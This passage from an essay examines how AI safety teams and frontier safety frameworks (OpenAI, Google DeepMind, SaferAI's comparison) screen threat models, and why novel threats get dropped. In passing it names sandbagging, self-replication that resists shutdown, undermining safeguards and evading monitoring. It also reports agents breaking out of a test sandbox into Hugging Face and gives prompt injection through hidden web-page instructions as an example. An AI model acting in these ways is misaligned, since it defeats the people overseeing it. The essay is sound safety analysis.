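Without a language model, the students rejected between a quarter and two fifths of the real threats. The rules may have encouraged this by requiring students to justify every threat they kept but none that they discarded. Such a requirement could especially disadvantage novel threats, which have no past case to cite. With the model's advice, students kept more of both the real and the bogus threats, and those who also had the diagram could barely tell the two apart. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far less capable than current models, and every student who had it accepted its first answer.

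Mbaka and Tuma did not vary how novel the threats were, and they let the students keep as many as they liked. People could also disagree about which threats were bogus. In one, an attacker without an account submits code to a GitHub repository. The researchers ruled it out because owners can set rules that block this, but a student might reasonably have worried about an owner who had not set them. A novel threat would leave even more room for such disagreements.

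There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI safety team, or anyone else, chooses a limited number of AI threat models from a list where some are novel and others familiar. The existing studies each cover part of the question:

| Evidence | What people did | Did novelty vary? | How far it carries over to AI safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming experiments | Chose a few ideas from a list | Yes | Moderately: the task is similar, but people chose things they wanted |
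| Mbaka and Tuma | Discarded threats | Not deliberately | Moderately for losing real threats, not at all for losing novel ones |
| Fox-Glassman and Weber | Rated well-known hazards | Slightly | Weakly: almost none of the hazards seemed new |
| *Auspex* | Judged threats drafted by AI | Not deliberately | Weakly: it suggests a reason for rejection |
| Thompson and colleagues | Generated and prioritised threats | Not deliberately | Weakly: it describes how experts work, not how well they choose |
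| Scandariato and colleagues, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Generated threats or safety requirements | Not deliberately | Very weakly: nobody shortened a list |

On this evidence, it is easier to predict that teams will drop novel threats for being hard to test than for seeming implausible. A team that wants results by a deadline has an obvious reason to choose threats with ready-made tests, and novel threats have no such tests. It is much less clear whether people also find novel threats less plausible than they should, because the findings on risk perception conflict and none of the experiments on threats separated the novel ones from the rest.

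## The screening rules AI developers publish

Safety teams rarely explain in public why they dropped a threat, but at least a dozen AI developers have published the rules they use to decide which risks get the most attention. These documents are usually called frontier safety frameworks. In each one, the company names a few kinds of severe risk, describes how capable a model would have to be to make each risk serious, and promises safeguards for models that reach that level.

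In its framework, OpenAI states the criteria a risk must meet to get onto its main list. One is that the risk must be measurable. A threat that is hard to measure is therefore at a disadvantage, even if the people applying the criteria would like to keep it.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists. The main list, the Tracked Categories, has three entries: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI measures these before each major release and promises not to release a model that crosses a set threshold without adequate safeguards. A capability gets onto this list if it creates a risk that passes five tests, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework from Meta.

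| Test | What it requires | Likely effect on a novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Somewhat against: no past case shows that the pathway works |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for harm | Strongly against: no test exists yet |
| Severe | A plausible threat model would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Slightly against: no past losses help to estimate the damage |
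| Net new | People could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at least not at that scale or cost | In favour |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right | Depends on the threat: slow harms tend to fail |

The effects in the last column are inferences from the wording. Only the net new test clearly favours novelty, and even there a "new" threat can have a close precedent. OpenAI compares the outcome with what people could do without advanced AI, not with what safety teams already know about. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon passes the test, although this is one of the most familiar threats in the field.

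The plausibility test requires only a pathway that someone can describe, which a good threat model already contains. OpenAI does not require a past incident, and it adds in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. The outcome depends heavily on how strictly people apply the test, because a pathway that convinces one expert may seem speculative to another.

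Measurability is a bigger obstacle, both because somebody has to build the test and because OpenAI wants evaluations of what a model can do. The hypothetical pair of monitoring systems would be easy to test in a laboratory, but the failure comes from the way they adapt to each other, so an evaluation of either model alone would probably miss it. The threat could therefore still fail OpenAI's measurability criterion.

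The invented hospital example would probably fail for another reason, which is that the harm is neither immediate nor beyond repair. Details disappear from patients' records gradually, and a hospital that noticed could change its software. This reason is unrelated to novelty, but if many novel threats are slow and undramatic, the test will still remove a lot of them.

Once a category is on the main list, OpenAI treats a lack of precedent as a reason for more concern. It sets two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it presents "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Critical models need safeguards while they are still in development. So a completely new kind of cyberattack would get OpenAI's most serious treatment, but an equally new threat outside the tracked categories would have to pass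 the five tests first.

### Where risks go when they fail

OpenAI keeps its second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not pass all five tests. In April 2025 it had five entries:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
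- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

For the risks on its second list, OpenAI promises to develop the threat models, look for ways to measure the capabilities and publish summaries where it can. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the framework. The second list has no thresholds that would stop a release, and some of the planned responses depend on the main list. For example, OpenAI plans stronger safeguards against models undermining oversight only if those models have already crossed a threshold in a Tracked Category.

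The nuclear entry shows that familiar threats can also fail the screening rules. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but says it cannot fully study them because much of the necessary information is secret. That secrecy makes the danger hard to measure, but has no bearing on whether it is real.

The autonomy entries are more relevant to novel threats. Autonomy was on the main list in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI split it up, kept self-improvement on the main list and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the second. It explained that the threat models for these were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked risks receive, but did not say that the threats had become less likely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the changes, describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature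 evaluations. A threat with no existing test hardly fits that description, so at first it can be placed on the second list at best.

A place on the second list may still be useful. By May 2026 OpenAI had drafted severity levels for loss of control, which cover autonomy, evading monitoring and underperforming on tests. It called most of them exploratory. It also had legal reasons to write them, so the second list may not be the reason these risks stayed under consideration.

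Listing a threat does not guarantee that it gets much attention either. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills could get around its monitoring and its sandboxes (the sealed environments in which it tests models). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", but OpenAI's screening rules had kept this threat. The failure came later, when the company, by Pachocki's own account, underestimated the model and was not monitoring it.

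### The cost of requiring every test

Each of the five tests sounds reasonable, and a threat might have a fair chance of passing any one of them. Passing all five is much harder. Suppose that a familiar threat passes each test with a probability of 0.9, and that the tests are independent, so that passing one does not change the chance of passing another. The probability of passing all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

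Now suppose that a novel threat does equally well on three tests but has only an even chance on plausibility and on measurability:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18

The familiar threat passes screening 59% of the time and the novel one 18%. At those rates, about 18 of the 30 familiar threats on the invented long list would pass, and about 2 of the 10 novel ones. If the team then filled its 8 places at random from the threats that passed, it would keep about 0.75 novel threats on average, compared with 2 if it had drawn at random from the whole list.

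The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A team that can trace every step of a threat may also find it easier to build a test for it, so novel threats that pass for plausibility would be more likely to pass for measurability too. The share of novel threats that survive could range from zero, if none that pass for plausibility also pass for measurability, to 36%, if all of them do.

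| Rule | Familiar threats that pass (of 30) | Novel threats that pass (of 10) | Novel threats among the 8 chosen | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tests, independent | 17.7 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| All five tests, with the same novel threats passing plausibility and measurability | 17.7 | 3.6 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| Four independent tests, without measurability | 19.7 | 3.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

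Dropping the measurability test would double the number of novel threats that pass. The second list has a similar but weaker effect for threats that fail only this test.

The net new test is unlikely to make up for the lower survival rate of novel threats. The calculation gave familiar and novel threats the same 0.9 chance of passing it, which may understate the novel threats' advantage. But the two survival rates would match only if the test rejected 72% of the familiar threats while still passing 90% of the novel ones. It probably doesn't reject that many familiar threats, since OpenAI's main list consists entirely of familiar dangers that passed.

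All these probabilities are invented. OpenAI also applies its tests to broad capabilities rather than single threat models, and it describes its assessment as holistic, which leaves room for judgement. A survival ratio of 0.37 would not prove bias either, since some of the rejected threats may be impossible. Experiments on brainstorming have found that how a team words its criteria can also change what people choose.

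### From unknown unknowns to foreseeable risks

In the "Beta" version of its first framework, OpenAI (2023) called its tracked risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated workstream on "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, was to look for such risks and argue for adding them to the list. Its findings would go into a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board.

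The methods OpenAI mentioned for keeping this promise were following new research and monitoring how people misused its models. Both can reveal a risk that is new to OpenAI, but neither helps much with a threat that has no incidents or literature behind it. OpenAI also planned to develop a severity scale for any new category, so some form of measurement already mattered in 2023. Still, a team with this job had a reason to keep unusual candidates under consideration, and it could argue for them in its monthly report.

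The 2025 version of the framework drops the dedicated workstream for finding unexpected risks, though OpenAI can still add such risks to its Tracked Categories. It says it will review the categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and that it draws on its own research and outside experts.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The announcement calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026), so the new document supplements the old one. The new framework defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", wording that follows the California law. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the older framework's, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident.

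These changes have opposite effects on novel threats. The lower bar admits many harms that would have been too small before, perhaps including a serious version of the missed alarms, but the word "foreseeable" could exclude some of them again. Anyone who writes down a threat in a brainstorm has foreseen it in the everyday sense, but a lawyer might ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected it, and a threat with no precedent might fail that test. OpenAI does not define the word, and the definition in which it appears "includes" foreseeable risks, so OpenAI has not strictly ruled out others.

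The rules may soon change again. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The improvements to monitoring, alignment and security that OpenAI described in August could catch unexpected behaviour from a capable model, but they would not change how a risk gets onto the list.

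### How persuasion left the list and came back

In 2023, persuasion was one of OpenAI's four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI defined four levels of persuasion risk. At the lowest, a model's output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At the highest, the model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

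The 2025 framework dropped persuasion and did not move it to the second list. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating influence operations. It did not explain why a model persuasive enough to be a weapon for controlling nation-states would fall short of severe harm. It may have decided, without saying so, that no model was likely to become that persuasive.

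The point about society is a sensible reason for a company to put its effort elsewhere, but it isn't one of the five tests, which shows that people can use criteria beyond those on a published list. The point concerns who can fix a problem, whereas the tests are supposed to establish how dangerous the problem is and whether anyone can measure it.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought the subject back as harmful manipulation, one of the four categories in its new framework. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other attempts to distort people's behaviour. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but is still working out how to do so for this one. It has set no levels for harmful manipulation, and still believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

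OpenAI most likely resumed covering persuasion because of the law. The European code requires every developer that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI now covers the same four. An outside list can lead a company to restore a well-known risk like persuasion, but it offers no such protection to a novel threat, which by definition is not on anyone's list.

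### Deferral at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has been unusually open about putting speculative risks aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes the company's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. They give priority to risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and defer "even more speculative risks to future research".

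One deferred risk is goal drift. A model that thinks for a long time while in use might revise its basic concepts, and its goals might change with them, which could undo its safety training. Shah and colleagues judged that models were still far too weak at this kind of learning for the risk to be pressing, and recommended monitoring whether they get better at it. They also deferred risks from models that edit their own internal parameters and novel risks from superintelligence.

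Their argument for deferral is that safeguards based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful, and that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how the dangerous capability works. They also argue that AI capabilities do not usually make large jumps when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually, so a deferred risk should become visible before it does any damage. The argument depends most on this last claim, because without it, the evidence could come only after a disaster had begun.

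The argument is fairly strong for a threat that depends on a capability nobody has built yet, but much weaker for one that needs no new capability. For example, hospital staff could start writing for an AI summariser with the software they have today, and measuring AI progress would give no warning. Shah and colleagues class most harms of this kind as structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations or AI systems together, with no single one at fault. They exclude these risks on separate grounds, because each tends to need its own solution and a developer acting alone can do little about them. Leaving them out is reasonable if somebody else works on them.

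Decisions to defer a risk also need regular review. The case for setting goal drift aside was based on how AI models performed up to early 2025, and they have improved greatly since.

DeepMind's own framework is narrower than this research plan. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its main thresholds to pick out the critical threats that need the strictest treatment, and that its risk assessments include systematic risk identification. In April 2026 it added thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. More levels allow a finer response to known dangers, but they do not by themselves help the framework cover dangers nobody has identified yet.

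The European code differs because it also requires a developer to compile a long list of other possible risks and select the systemic ones. A novel threat can be included this way, but only if the developer selects it, whereas the four named risks are included automatically.

### Twelve frameworks compared

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They first published the results in December 2025, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A score of 0% on a criterion means that the framework does not mention it, and 10% means that the framework barely mentions it. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

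Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on finding previously unknown risks before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones. The companies did better on known risks, where OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Most monitor two to four kinds of risk, and few explain why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but SaferAI found that neither explains why the excluded risks don't meet them.

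Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication, along with nuclear and radiological risks, partly because research on them is young and often lacks clear threat models or developed methods. That may be a fair description of the research, but as a screening rule it counts against novel threats. It is also circular, since excluding a threat leads fewer people to study it, and the lack of research then keeps it excluded.

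Developers' rules are a little better at covering new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for describing a way to identify new kinds of risk in models already in use. Meta also scored 75% for incorporating new risks into its assessments, and it promises periodic workshops on threat modelling. But SaferAI notes that Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss a danger that is still developing.

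These scores measure what companies have promised in one type of document. SaferAI gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red-teaming that the company had described in a 2022 research paper, because the practice did not appear in Anthropic's framework. The scores do not cover the third version of that framework, which Anthropic published in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. That involvement can't explain the low scores on unknown risks, since G42 did badly there too.

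Developers have a good defence of narrow rules. A threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it, which it can't do for a risk it can't measure. A promise to stop work over such a risk would probably never take effect or would be applied arbitrarily. Every category also needs specialists to build tests and safeguards, and a company that tracked fifty would handle most of them badly. Finding threats without precedent is hard in any case, and Ziosi and colleagues count it among the field's unsolved problems. These are strong reasons to keep the main list short, but weaker reasons to stop looking for new candidates, which needs a few people and no thresholds. A second list for immature risks helps with candidates the company has already noticed, if someone goes back to it.

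Published rules also leave out most of what an outsider would need to check for bias. A published framework shows the short list, but calculating the survival ratio also requires the long one. SaferAI found no company that published the probability and severity scores it used to set priorities. So outsiders can't tell how many capabilities OpenAI considered before it settled on its three Tracked Categories, or how many of those it rejected were novel.

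Companies may also do more than their frameworks require. OpenAI has used AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had misbehaved. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to list. OpenAI also gave a few employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and noticed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access and wrote new tests. In September 2026 it began publishing reports on such cases, starting with six, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. All of this work starts from something a model has already done, so it doesn't help with threats that have been brainstormed but not yet observed.

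## Preparing the list and wording the criteria

The published frameworks deal with broad categories of risk, but a team that has just finished a brainstorm has only notes. Someone has to turn those notes into a list that other people can score, and an unusual threat can get left out at this step without anyone deciding to reject it.

### Losses before anyone scores

The easiest way to lose an unusual threat is to merge it with a familiar one. In the invented hospital example, staff change how they write notes to suit an AI summariser. If the list already has an entry about AI summaries that omit medical details, whoever tidies it will probably combine the two, since both end with details missing from a patient's record. But the causes differ, so a team that tested for the familiar risk by comparing summaries with the original notes would miss the novel one, because staff had left the details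 out of the notes.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem on a large scale in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected 2,863 risks from model cards, which developers write to describe the models they publish on Hugging Face, and used GPT-4o to classify them under each of two existing taxonomies. The taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository has a category for failures and limitations of the AI system itself, which received 37% of the risks. An older taxonomy from DeepMind has no such category. Risks that did not clearly fit anywhere in it were placed under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62% of the catalogue, while the nearest MIT category held 44%. The difference suggests that roughly 500 risks were put there because no category suited them, though the estimate is imprecise because the two categories have different boundaries. A more capable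 model would not have helped much, since the right category did not exist. Most of the misplaced risks were probably ordinary technical faults, but a novel threat is even less likely to fit an existing category.

Removing duplicates carries a similar danger. When two entries were close enough in wording and meaning, Rao and colleagues kept the longer one. They then reviewed the list by hand, taking care to keep entries that added some detail. This manual check matters because the shorter of two similar entries may describe the unusual mechanism.

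Clustering software, which groups texts by similarity of meaning, can lose an odd entry in two ways. It can discard the entry, as in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), which excludes sentences with few close neighbours as noise. It can also put the entry in the nearest group. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of work on the weaknesses of language models, reassigned outliers this way after many proved to closely resemble an existing group. Both choices are reasonable for finding the main topics in a large body of text, but a safety team also needs the exceptions. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a more suitable method, which includes outliers in the search for themes and provides an "Other" category for minority points.

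A group's heading can also omit one of its entries. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three customer questions, two about booking train tickets and one about cancelling a ticket for a refund. The automatic summary mentions only booking. A team that scored only the headings would never consider the refund. Nobody seems to have measured how many novel threats safety teams lose in this way.

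Very short entries are another problem. Rao and colleagues found risks as vague as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", and one text-to-video model came with the warning "outputs realistic faces". They argue that an entry should at least specify the situation where the harm might occur. This matters most for novel threats. The note "alarms cancel out" may remind its author of two monitoring systems that learn to ignore each other, but a colleague who scores it a week later won't know what it means.

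Finally, people may not read the whole list. Rietzschel watched video recordings of the groups that chose ideas for better teaching, and noticed that they often leafed quickly through their ideas until somebody pointed out a favourite, which the group then discussed. This was an informal observation, not a count, but it suggests that an idea nobody remembered liking might not be discussed.

### When language models write the list

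A team could ask a language model to write or extend the long list, but if every team did this, they might all start from much the same list of obvious risks.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, found some support for this. They compared several automated methods on the risks of companion chatbots, using 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had written in workshops. The simplest method asked one language model for a list. The most elaborate simulated a network of people with different roles, such as a parent, a pharmacist and a policy maker, who passed risks to one another. It gave priority to risks raised by people who linked otherwise separate groups. On a five-point scale for novelty, this network scored about 1.1 points higher than the single model. Of the three networks tested, the one that imitated a corporate hierarchy did worst,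 and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the simulated middle managers toned down unusual reports from below.

These scores are a poor measure of ideas that only the language models had, because Zhou and colleagues compared the methods by matching their risks to the practitioners' risks. A risk that no practitioner had written could not raise a method's score. All the methods together matched only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks. A team that relied on a language model alone could therefore miss many risks that its own members would have written, though not all of the missed risks would be unusual.

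Lists written by people can be just as repetitive. Rao and colleagues examined 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, and 96% had a section copied exactly from another card. Zhou and colleagues also found that a language model's list can be a better starting point than one from expert practitioners. In their study, 11 teams of chatbot users explored the consequences of risks on a list they were given. The six teams given the model's list came up with 21.1 risks each on average, compared with 15.6 for the five given the practitioners' list. The whole difference came from indirect consequences, which people usually find harder to think of. The sample was small, though, and the additional risks were not necessarily novel.

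Two studies of computer security also found wider coverage with language models:

- In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people looked for security weaknesses, half of them with access to a language model. The group with access found 104 distinct problems and the other group 62. The first group still missed some of the problems that the second group found.
- In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), a tool based on a language model covered all 10 weaknesses in the AI customer support of a practice banking application, and an older tool covered none. Two separate runs covered 54 and 52 of the application's 63 known weaknesses, and the two combined covered 58.

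The second study counted weaknesses that the researchers already knew about, so it couldn't measure whether either tool found new ones. Still, the results suggest having people write down their own ideas first, then running a language model several times from different points of view and keeping the ideas from both. Using models to score the list is riskier, since simulated experts gave less varied estimates than human experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

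### Crossing out or marking

Once the list is tidy, the team can make a first cut by either marking the entries worth keeping or crossing out the others. Research on decisions has found that people keep more options when they cross out entries, although the two methods should logically give the same result.

Rietzschel thought that crossing out weak ideas might save good ones that people would otherwise discard too early. In the test, 55 psychology students each spent 15 minutes listing ways to improve teaching in their department. Some then marked the ideas that deserved further thought, some crossed out the ones that didn't, and the rest went straight to choosing the best idea.

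Students who crossed out weak ideas kept an average of 10.0 under consideration, while those who marked good ones kept 5.9. But the ideas they finally chose were no more original, averaging about 2.2 for originality after crossing out and 2.45 after marking, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither figure differed reliably from the average for all the ideas the students had written. Each student chose only one idea, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Crossing out probably left students with more ideas to consider without changing what they looked for, so those who preferred familiar ideas could still choose one.

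### Asking for the best or the most creative

Rietzschel's first attempts at a seemingly more direct remedy, telling people what to look for, failed. Among the 30 students who chose from ready-made lists, those told to pick original and feasible ideas reported relying on originality much more than the others did (3.79 against 1.67 on a five-point scale), but their choices were no more original. In the crossing-out experiment, half of the 55 students were given the same two criteria, again with no clear effect. Both experiments were small, but a team that says it took novelty into account should still check whether its short list includes novel threats.

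Rietzschel suspected that people saw originality and feasibility as opposites and did not know how to satisfy both, so the next experiment left feasibility out of the instructions. Rietzschel selected 50 ideas for improving teaching that covered the full range of originality and feasibility, and reworded those that were hard to understand. Each of 85 students received the same 50 ideas. Half had to pick the four best and the other half the four most creative. About half of each group first rated every idea for originality, feasibility and desirability, one at a time on a computer. The others rated the ideas after choosing.

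| Instruction | Rated every idea first? | Originality of picks | Feasibility of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | No | 1.92 | 2.87 |
| Pick the best | Yes | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| Pick the most creative | No | 2.61 | 2.85 |
| Pick the most creative | Yes | 2.94 | 2.73 |
| Average of all 50 ideas | | 2.18 | 2.94 |

Students asked to choose the best ideas picked ones that averaged 1.96 for originality, clearly below the pool's average, while those asked to choose the most creative ideas picked ones that averaged 2.78, clearly above it. Changing a few words in the instructions turned a bias against original ideas into a preference for them.

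The students could recognise originality. Their ratings of it agreed closely with the trained raters' (a coefficient of .87), but the students did not think of originality as part of what makes an idea good. The harder they said they had tried to pick the best ideas, the more they had also tried to pick feasible ones (a correlation of .64) and desirable ones (.70), and the less they had tried to pick original ones (−.40).

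Rating every idea first did not reliably make the picks more original under either instruction, so making everyone read the whole list carefully may not be enough to save novel threats. Rating did affect feasibility. Among students who had rated the ideas, those asked to pick creative ones chose less feasible ideas than those asked to pick the best, while among the other students there was almost no difference. Rietzschel suggests that rating made it easier to trade originality and feasibility against each other.

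Students told to pick the most creative ideas did so, but they were less satisfied with their choices, at 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.27. The instructions had not changed their minds about which ideas were good. A safety team told to pick novel threats might likewise do so and then neglect them.

The 40 invented risks illustrate how much the wording could matter. Suppose the 10 novel risks each score 4 for originality and the 30 familiar ones each score 1.57, so the list averages 2.18, like the students' pool. A short list of 8 that averaged 1.96 would include about 1.3 novel risks, and one that averaged 2.78 would include about 4. The survival ratio would rise from about 0.6 to 2. If the novel risks scored 5 and the full list's average stayed the same, the two short lists would include about 1.5 and 3.3 novel risks.

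Rietzschel's experiment shows that wording can change which ideas people pick, but not that the new picks are the right ones. A safety team that asked for the most creative threats would also keep more of the ones that could not happen. Still, "the most important risks" is probably closer to "the best ideas" than it sounds, so a team that wants novelty to count has to say so in its criteria.

### Starting from a more original list

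Rietzschel and colleagues tested whether a better long list makes up for poor choices. They had 102 students brainstorm for 20 minutes and then each choose one idea. Half worked on the broad problem of improving the department's teaching, and half on the narrower one of improving its lectures. The researchers also asked some students to aim for originality in both writing and choosing ideas, and the others to draw on their own experience.

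The narrower problem did produce more original lists, with an average of 2.33 compared with 2.18. But it had no reliable effect on the originality of the final choice. The instructions did:

| Instruction | Originality of the list | Originality of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on your experience | 2.19 | 2.12 |
| Aim for originality | 2.31 | 2.64 |

The students who aimed for originality achieved it, and their choices were about as feasible as everyone else's.

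A safety team could apply the first finding by replacing "How could this model cause harm?" with a series of narrower questions, such as how it could cause harm while monitoring a power grid. If the finding holds for threats as it did for ideas about lectures, the long list will become more original. But the short list will not contain more novel threats unless the team also changes how it chooses threats from the long list.

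### The standards people bring with them

People without explicit criteria still apply some of their own. Blair and Mumford (2007), in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, tried to identify these. They asked 165 students at the University of Oklahoma to imagine working for a charitable foundation that was deciding which projects to fund. The students picked the better idea in each of 72 pairs, then recommended ideas for funding from all 144. Four doctoral students had rated the ideas on 12 qualities, including originality, risk and ease of understanding.

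In the pairs, students picked ideas that fitted social norms 57% of the time and ideas likely to bring quick results 55% of the time. They picked original ideas 40% of the time and risky ones 41%, compared with an average of 48% across the 12 qualities. They also recommended only 5.1% of the original ideas, compared with an average of 6.3%. The instructions described the foundation's goal as expanding along "new and useful avenues", but, as in Rietzschel's experiments, mentioning novelty together with a practical aim did not protect original ideas.

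Blair and Mumford's design may exaggerate the bias against original ideas in the paired comparisons. One idea in each pair had to score high on at least six qualities, so people would tend to reject ideas with a quality that seldom occurs alongside the others. Originality may well be such a quality.

Students slightly preferred easily understood ideas when comparing pairs (53%), but recommended them slightly less often than average (5.6%). Ideas with a complete description did worst, perhaps because they seemed too simple to need funding. Explaining a threat fully may therefore not help it onto the short list, but it is still worth doing because people need to understand a threat to judge it.

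The students also chose under different conditions. Some had 20 minutes for the whole task, while others had as long as they liked. Some could recommend only five ideas, while others could recommend as many as they thought deserved funding.

| Condition | Average share recommended | Share of original ideas recommended | Original ideas relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many ideas as deserved it | 9.2% | 7.4% | 0.80 |
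| Only five ideas | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.82 |
| No time limit | 7.8% | 5.4% | 0.69 |
| 20 minutes | 4.8% | about 4.8% | about 1 |

The share of original ideas recommended under the time limit is calculated from the published averages. Blair and Mumford conclude that original ideas did better when students could recommend as many as they liked, but so did all other kinds of ideas, and the original ones remained at almost the same disadvantage. A longer shortlist would therefore probably keep more novel threats without making the selection any fairer to them.

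More surprisingly, original ideas did relatively badly when students had plenty of time and about as well as average when they had to hurry. Blair and Mumford think that time pressure kept students from applying their usual standards. That would reduce the bias by making the choice more haphazard, so it isn't a good reason to rush a safety team. But the result suggests that a long, careful discussion can work against novel threats if the team applies the wrong standards.

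### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Safety teams normally score each risk on likelihood and severity. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts in AI safety and ethics, defined the level of a risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. This formula can put novel threats at a disadvantage when raters have to enter a likelihood they do not know, even though neither factor mentions novelty.

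In this example, raters score two entries from the invented list for likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the two numbers. The familiar entry is a web page with hidden instructions that take over an agent. Raters have seen this happen and give it 4 on both, for a score of 16. The novel entry is the pair of monitoring systems that learn to dismiss each other's alarms. Raters give it 5 for severity because a missed emergency could be disastrous, but they have no past cases from which to judge how likely it is. If they enter a 2 for likelihood because it sounds unlikely, it scores 10 and ranks below the familiar one. If they enter the whole range they could defend, say 1 to 4, it scores anywhere from 5 to 20, a range that includes the familiar entry's 16.

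The single score of 10 therefore doesn't show that the novel threat may be the more serious of the two. But if the four likelihoods are equally probable, its average score is 12.5, still below 16, so the range alone doesn't justify choosing it. The range does give the team a reason to find out more. If a short study could settle the likelihood before the team committed itself, the team would stay with the familiar threat at 16 three times in four and switch to the novel one at 20 once in four, for an average of 17. The study would raise the average by at most one point, so the team should run it only if it takes few resources. The laboratory test of the two monitoring systems might qualify.

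The result also depends on what the levels mean. Multiplying them assumes that a likelihood of 4 is twice as great as a likelihood of 2. But if each level on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, the team should add the levels, because that gives the same ranking as multiplying the actual probabilities and damages.

| Threat | Likelihood level | Severity level | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
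|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Novel | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Novel | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Novel | 3 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Novel | 4 | 5 | 20 | 9 |

At a likelihood of 3, the novel threat scores slightly lower when the ratings are multiplied and ties when they are added. If a rater enters 2 out of caution, it scores lower under both methods. Nobody has measured how often safety teams enter a low number to mean "don't know", but they can't record that answer on a form with room for only one number.

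### Specimen instructions

A team could deal with several of these problems by scoring novelty separately from risk. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by having experts rate each risk on separate scales for plausibility, likelihood, severity and novelty. Because they kept novelty out of the combined score, they could see that ranking risks by the most connected roles gave the highest combined score, while ranking by the roles that linked separate groups gave the highest novelty.

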